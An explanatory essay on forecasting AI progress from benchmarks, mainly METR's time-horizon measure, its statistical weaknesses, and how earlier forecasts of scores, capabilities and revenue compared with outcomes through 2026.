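Agreeing on a checklist settles what would count as AGI but doesn't predict when it will arrive. To get a date from test scores, a forecaster needs an indicator that evaluators measure repeatedly, a curve for its growth, a threshold on the same scale, and an argument that crossing the threshold matters.

The choice of indicator can determine the forecast. OpenAI has proposed tracking its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, before they are trained further. TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in the figures OpenAI published, although they came out almost three years apart. A forecaster who extrapolated perplexity in 2025 would have predicted stagnation, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later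 stages of training, which this measure leaves out.

### Why percentages extrapolate badly

Most benchmark scores are percentages, so they can't exceed 100. If the best score on a test rises from 60 to 80 percent in a year, a straight line predicts 100 percent a year later and 120 percent the year after that. A logistic (S-shaped) curve stays below 100 percent because it assumes that the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each year. In this example the odds rose from 1.5 to 1 to 4 to 1, a factor of about 2.7, so the curve predicts 91 percent after one more year and 97 percent after two. This is a sensible forecast of the score, but it is little use for later years because the test will be saturated by then.

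Scores near the floor also make extrapolation harder. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observe that some benchmark makers select questions that the best current models get wrong. Older models then score close to zero, and newer models reach the ceiling sooner and sooner.

Epoch AI avoids this by linking many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but a point on that index has no meaning outside it. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose to measure tasks by the time they take a person, a unit that everyone already understands and that has no upper limit.

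### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, even if the model itself needs only one hour.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest 66, such as guessing which of four files contains a password, take a developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 range from about a minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) to around 30 hours. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, for instance, takes 56 minutes. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. A computer program scores all the answers.

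METR then timed people with relevant skills but no inside knowledge of the project. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For example, successful attempts of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a typical task had about four human attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks in its January 2026 version, METR had no usable times and relied on a value from an expert instead.

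Each model attempts the tasks as well, usually several times. METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more capable model has a higher a, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR uses the time a task takes humans as a stand-in for its difficulty, instead of estimating difficulty from the answers, as is usual in item response theory.

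At 50 percent success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). With t in minutes, a = 3.54 and b = 0.6, the 50 percent horizon is about 60 minutes. At 80 percent success the left side is about 1.39, which gives a horizon of 12 minutes. The same model would complete 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 14 percent of eight-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues (2025) found a roughly fivefold gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons, but the gap can be much wider. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The article concludes that the model improves on its predecessors most on longer tasks. But part of the gap may come from the curve used to estimate the horizons, which has only two parameters and so can't fit short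 and long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that when a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and its 80 percent horizon can fall, even if it has become no worse at short ones. METR kept the curve partly because it was easy to understand and partly because the 80 percent figure had been something of an afterthought.

Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

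### From seven months per doubling to under four

The original study, published in March 2025, covered 13 models released since 2019. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching roughly 50 minutes for the best models. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. By extending the trend, they estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

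Newer measurements have replaced that estimate. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements again on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The doubling time is still about 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

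The earlier figures in this table come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours |

The horizon doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about every three and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Each rate comes from only two models, and METR changed the tasks along the way, but both rates are consistent with the faster trend.

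### Turning the trend into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the date at which it reaches a target is

date = now + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

Suppose the current horizon is 40 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The target is 50 times the current horizon, which is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 20 months, so a forecast starting in November 2026 reaches the target in the summer of 2028. At the original rate of seven months per doubling, it takes about 40 months, until early 2030.

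| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40 hours to 167 hours, a working month | 2.1 | 7 | 14 |
| From 40 hours to 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| To 2,000 hours, if the true current horizon is 92 hours | 4.4 | 16 | 31 |
| To 2,000 hours, if the true current horizon is 17 hours | 6.8 | 25 | 48 |
| To 2,000 hours, if the true current horizon is 4 hours | 9.0 | 32 | 63 |
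| To 2,000 hours at 80 percent success, if that horizon is now 8 hours | 8.0 | 29 | 56 |

The formula is much more sensitive to some errors than others. An error in the current horizon moves the date by a fixed number of months, however distant the target. If METR's figure were ten times too high, the date would be 12 months later at the faster rate. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target, and going from 3.6 months to seven nearly doubles the wait. Kwa and colleagues defended their original forecast on similar grounds, arguing that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that could do many software tasks lasting days or weeks.

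### How well anyone knows the current horizon

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the suite contains some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The suite had few tasks that the best models of early 2026 usually failed. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the fast rate. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical accident. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

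Although a scale measured in hours has no maximum, METR's suite has a longest task, so it can saturate just as a percentage score can. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the most important tasks in the original suite had mostly taken people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of this version too, at about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could build new software tasks fast enough to keep up. Agents had already written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

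The human times are also uncertain. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calculates that the original study had only about three successful timings per task, by engineers recruited mainly through METR employees' professional network. The engineers were paid by the hour, which Witkin thinks gave them a reason to work slowly. That is only partly right, because METR also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so people who expected to win had a reason to hurry. By Witkin's account of the bonuses, someone earning $80 an hour on a task that averages four hours would make $480 by finishing in four hours, $640 by taking six, and $720 by beating everyone else in three.

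The data also contains odd results. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that the contributor wrote in two versions. METR estimated 18 hours for the easy version and 10 for the hard one.

Whose work is timed can matter more than how many people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A model that matches a contractor on a 40-hour job of this kind may therefore be doing what would take a maintainer only about two to eight hours. In the formula, this difference adds 8 to 15 months at the faster rate.

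ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's times were all off by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Someone who gives up after a day would have needed more than a day, so leaving such people out makes the task look shorter than it is.

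So Witkin's criticism is a good reason to distrust the claim that a model has a 40-hour horizon, but a weaker reason to distrust the slope. A factor of 2.3 moves the 2,000-hour date by about four months at the faster rate. This holds only if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than the graph shows.

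Contamination could affect the slope too. Witkin found that of 35 groups of tasks in the suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private to prevent training on them, but that doesn't help when solutions are already online. If newer models have memorized more of these solutions than older ones, some of the measured growth is spurious.

### Whether the doubling continues

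The formula assumes a steady doubling. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line is nearly automatic, because once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will tend to land on the trend. This argument is hard to accept as it stands. Each curve describes a single model and, as Nguyen and Fithian note, the fit doesn't use release dates, so the models' results could still have bunched together or leveled off. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* also replied that many other curves produce the same exponential trend.

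However, METR selects which models to test. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that staff skip some releases for lack of capacity, and METR has also left out models that were far behind the best at the time. The trend line therefore tracks models that set records, and a slowdown would appear only as a longer wait between them.

The claim that only an exponential fits is harder to defend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's data from the January 2026 version. All four fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A forecaster can't choose between them from past horizons alone, and has to rely on a view about what drives progress.

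*METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. Companies could expand this training cheaply while it was a small part of their computing budgets. By this account, growth should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once the training takes up a large part of those budgets. As of November 2026, the reported doubling time had not lengthened.

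AI could also speed up its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also warned that the company's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement.

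Even modest changes in the doubling time can shift the projected date by several months. If every doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would go from 40 to 2,000 hours in about 20 months. If the first took 3.6 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, it would take about 16 months. If each took 10 percent longer, it would take about 26.

The growth rate may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the speed-up may be limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where a computer can check the answers. Defenders of METR's graph point to METR's later comparison of trends in several fields. In a reply on the news site Transformer, Witkin objects that many of the human times in that comparison are annotators' guesses and that companies train heavily for all of these tests.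 Similar trends across fields are therefore weaker confirmation than they would be if the tests had separate sources of error.

A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either, which is an example of Lewis's objection that equal steps on a scale of AI capability may not mean equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It mostly does, but between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly rises at all. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, even though both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 lies within this flat stretch, so it was probably less impressive than it looked. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the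 exponential trend, and their version predicts held-out results better than METR's does. Their finding matters for forecasts because there may be other flat or steep stretches between 40 and 2,000 hours, where few or no tasks exist to reveal them.

### When the test changes

Whenever METR adds harder tasks, forecasters have to decide whether the old and new results belong on the same trend line. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared results for the seven systems in the audit that METR had measured on both the original suite and the January 2026 version. One doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The ratio would have been 1 if the new tasks had changed every horizon by the same factor.

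On that estimate, a doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would become about 5.8 months on the new ones with no change in the models. The switch may therefore explain part of the apparent speed-up since 2025. It probably does not explain all of it, since even the top of Costa's interval would reduce seven months only to five, and Kwa and colleagues had already seen signs of faster growth on the original tasks. The estimate is also based on only seven systems. Costa calculates that a comparison this small can reliably detect only differences of about 25 percent or more, and that detecting a 10 percent difference would take about 31 shared systems. METR changed the suite again in November 2026, so the doubling times of 3.6 and seven months come from different tests as well as different years.

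Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. Costa compared the scores of six systems on both tests. When scores are converted to log-odds, a gain on the old test corresponds to a gain of almost the same size on the new one (a slope of 0.98), so a forecaster could continue the old trend after a simple shift. In plain percentages the slope is 1.31, and on a logarithmic scale it is 1.98. The forecast therefore depends on the choice of scale, and six systems are too few to determine which scale is right.

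Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, but found that the evidence could not support the planned analysis without strong extra assumptions, and so audited the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and the public record up to 12 August 2026. Costa had wanted to relate capability to the computing power used in training. This is a reasonable alternative to the calendar, since time alone doesn't improve models, and a forecast tied to dates would miss the effect of a slowdown in spending on computing.

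Only seven of the 62 systems had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. All 35 open models had compute estimates, but none had a horizon. Of the 27 closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, 26 had a horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. These gaps follow from what companies choose to disclose, so a forecaster can't treat them as random.

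Most of the evidence also comes from one group. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, such as benchmark scores and field experiments, 52 (73 percent) came from METR's time-horizon program. If METR's tasks or timings are biased, all 52 may share that bias. Costa selected the systems and results for a particular purpose, so the share in the whole literature could be quite different. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its methods made much of the audit possible. No second group has measured the same models over the same years with different tasks. Such measurements would let researchers estimate any bias in METR's results.

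### Why 2,000 hours?

Extrapolating even a perfect trend is useful only if we know what reaching the threshold would mean. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom TheZvi quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which value on OpenAI's perplexity graph. Without that knowledge, a forecaster can predict when perplexity will reach a certain number but not what models will then be able to do. Time horizons are easier to interpret because most people have some idea of what a year of work involves.

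METR's measure is only loosely connected to AGI. Kwa and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by the researcher Richard Ngo to measure general AI by the length of time over which a system outperforms most human experts at most tasks. METR's measure uses 50 percent success on a selection of mostly software tasks. A system could reach 2,000 hours on METR's scale and still fall well short of Ngo's standard because it failed too often or could do little besides programming. If the 50 percent horizon is five times the 80 percent horizon, requiring 80 percent success would alone push the projected date back about eight months at the faster rate.

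METR has expressed similar reservations from the beginning. Its post announcing the original results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), said that models could not yet reliably do fairly simple computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear what the rapid gains meant for the real world. That is still unclear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed only 46 percent of real research tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records undermine the extrapolations. METR has mostly responded to its critics by publishing its data, widening the range of tasks and repeating its warnings about noise. Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at similar rates on the tidier and messier halves of their tasks, but allowed that the trend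 might be slower for the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

Using METR's original method to confirm that a model had reached 2,000 hours would also be very hard. Four people attempting one year-long task would need about 8,000 hours, more than three times the total for all the human attempts in the 2025 study. At $50 to $100 an hour, that task would cost $400,000 to $800,000 before bonuses, and a usable suite would need dozens of such tasks. Evaluators will almost certainly have to estimate the human times instead, as METR has begun to do for its longest tasks.

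## How forecasts based on benchmarks have turned out

Many shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked, unlike a forecast that a model will complete year-long tasks in 2028. Some were about scores on particular tests. Others were about achievements that no test directly measures, such as solving a famous open problem, and a third kind was about AI's effects on the world, such as earning a certain revenue. A forecaster can be good at one kind and poor at the others.

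### Forecasts of scores, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
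|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given ranges as well as single numbers, and the results for MATH and MMLU fell far out in the tails of their forecasts. They were somewhat unlucky on MATH, where the record was 6.9 percent when the contest began and the 50.3 percent result came out on the day of the deadline. But a day's difference doesn't explain the error in another forecast, which Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record. The group gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50 percent on MATH by 2026, and AI did it in 2022.

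Forecasts for the following year were better. Steinhardt registered personal predictions in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell well within the predicted ranges. The Metaculus community did slightly better, while the Hypermind forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. Steinhardt also found that the reasoning behind the personal predictions had identified most of the sources of improvement but overlooked that bigger models would also train on more data.

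The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions, mainly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
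|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all four results, so anyone who underestimated that general improvement was likely to get all four wrong. Still, the superforecasters did worse than the experts on every one, which suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't transfer fully to AI.

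In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The Metaculus community had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts were only slightly better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and they were worse than its usual forecasts of numerical quantities.

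### Forecasts of scores since 2024

The best published record comes from a survey in which the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the survey's 421 participants with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
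| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70 to 87 percent of these ranges contained it, so participants judged their own uncertainty fairly realistically.

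The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 24 percent, up from the previous record of 2 percent. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already higher than the median forecast for a full year later among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward aimed somewhat too high, as Epoch AI notes. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so people had forecast a score on a partly different test.

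In 2026, benchmark scores again exceeded most forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with the results. Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, were higher than most people's but still too low. In August 2025, Todd estimated that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 percent a year before that.

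Todd attributes the errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a rate between the fast trend and the older, slower one. Todd also thought about gains in percentage points instead of ratios. If a score has just doubled from 2 to 4 percent, a forecaster who expects the same again should predict 8 percent, not 6. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting better afterward.

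Other forecasters still seem to have been relying on the slower trend in 2026. Todd made his formal forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, while Todd predicted 6 hours. The median forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, although METR had been reporting doublings in about half that time. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

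### Whether a trend line would have done better

In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. This result covers 38 questions, many about topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule predicting no change would have failed completely on MATH.

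A simple backtest gives a better idea of how extrapolation works on AI scores. It applies a forecasting method to past data and compares the predictions with what happened next. Suppose that at the end of 2025, when the best FrontierMath score was 40.7 percent, a forecaster extended the past year's progress by one more year. The forecaster could have used a straight line or an S-shaped curve, starting just before or just after o3.

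| Starting score, late 2024 | Straight line, end of 2026 | S-shaped curve, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 24%, with o3 | 57% | 60% |

The score was 94 percent by September. All four forecasts for that month were either too low or close to right, and all were much closer than 32 percent, though they were based on four more months of data than Todd had. The starting point mattered more than the shape of the curve. Treating o3 as a one-time jump would have led to a forecast more than 30 points off, while counting it as part of the trend and using the S-shaped curve would have led to one that was almost exactly right. Nobody could have known which approach was correct from only two data points.

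Time horizons give a similar result. In March 2025, the best models had a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes. If that horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the trend since 2019, it would have reached about 5 hours by September 2026. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 19 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which came out that month, is about 40 hours. METR changed its tasks in between and the estimate is noisy, but even a true figure of 20 hours would be four times what the long-run trend predicted.

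Forecasters can choose from so many starting points and curves that they can easily find a successful method once they know the results. Costa therefore recommends fixing the procedure for a backtest in advance and checking how often results fall within the predicted ranges after a benchmark changes.

### Capabilities outside the tests

Forecasts of original mathematics missed by much more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a model's proof on one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing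 new insights. The gap turned out to be small, since models reached 94 percent on FrontierMath by September 2026.

In this case, people would have forecast better if they had trusted the benchmark more. But mathematics may be unusually well suited to forecasting from benchmarks, because benchmark problems and open problems require much the same work and a computer can often check the answer.

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 65 percent chance of a higher rating for autonomy, 60 percent for cybersecurity, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI thinks participants did well on autonomy and cybersecurity because both rely heavily on coding and computer use, where people already expected fast progress. Many participants did not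 expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with weapons. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

Forecasters can also write their own tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers ten predictions in games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each area, the author chose one task that they thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. One of the easier tasks was to play *Pokémon*, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. These tasks cover things that no benchmark does, but somebody has to judge each result, and the author left much of the judging to AI models.

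### Effects on the world

The AI Digest participants did worst on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58 percent of their 80 percent confidence ranges included the actual figure. They overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

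Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from, and recommends collecting more. This is sensible, but revenue is a doubtful example, because participants had a revenue figure to start from and many assumed it would grow two- or threefold in a year. That figure was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from an up-to-date figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, a change from the earlier trend.

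The pattern continued in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but according to Todd, the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

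### Why one scenario was too fast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that by the end of 2025, measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

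This is compatible with Todd's conclusion that almost everyone expected too little, because *AI 2027* had predicted far more progress than most people did. Suppose that in a scenario, some quantity doubles four times in a year, while most forecasters expect it to double once. If it actually doubles 2.6 times, progress has run at 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The quantity has grown about sixfold instead of 16-fold, but it is still about three times what most forecasters expected. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

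The scenario describes what its authors considered the most likely course of events. Their median dates were later than those in the scenario because they thought long delays were more likely than equally large speed-ups.

The 65 percent figure depends on several judgments by people grading their own work. It comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, with a median of 84, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse indicator. The predictions also fared very differently:

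- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the leading company in the scenario had reached in June.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

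A small change in the estimated pace shifts the dates noticeably. In the scenario, AI automates programming about 21 months after publication and becomes superintelligent about 33 months after. At 65 percent of that pace, these milestones come after 32 and 51 months, at the end of 2027 and in the middle of 2029. At 75 percent, they come after 28 and 44 months, in August 2027 and December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay them further.

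The pace of progress relative to the scenario has changed. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent. METR later estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. If that estimate is right, AI's contribution to the speed of research is now five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of this much acceleration by November. The group is best known for expecting too much progress, but it underestimated the acceleration here. However, METR's estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company.

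### Whether the measures improved the forecasts

None of these studies gave benchmark scores to one group of forecasters and withheld them from a similar group, so none can isolate the effect of having them. The closest is the comparison of AI Digest participants before and after o3. One new score moved their forecasts for FrontierMath a long way, mostly in the right direction. But both groups already knew the older scores, and different people may have answered at different times. A proper experiment would give the scores to randomly chosen forecasters and compare the two groups' accuracy in predicting capabilities and effects that the benchmarks don't measure. Comparing their accuracy in predicting the scores themselves would be less informative, since people can hardly predict next year's score without knowing this year's.

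Committing to numbers has had some benefits, though no experiment has tested this. It helped Steinhardt and Todd each find specific errors in their reasoning, and Todd reports that correcting them led to better forecasts. A prediction of "impressive progress in mathematics" would have been too vague to reveal those errors.

Measures also let forecasters revise their dates quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain why Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, and METR's revised test showed faster growth than the old one. The second reason is weaker because, as Costa's comparison of the two versions suggests, some of the faster growth may come from the change of test. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent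 horizon needed for automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than because of a benchmark score. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The case against these measures is that they draw attention to whatever is easy to score. Participants in the AI Digest survey did best on the benchmark questions, which made up about half of the survey, but those questions are the least informative about AI's consequences. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's research problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can automate real research.

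The AI Futures Project came to share some of this concern. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows how long a horizon would be needed to automate a company's programming, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now also use revenue and "uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

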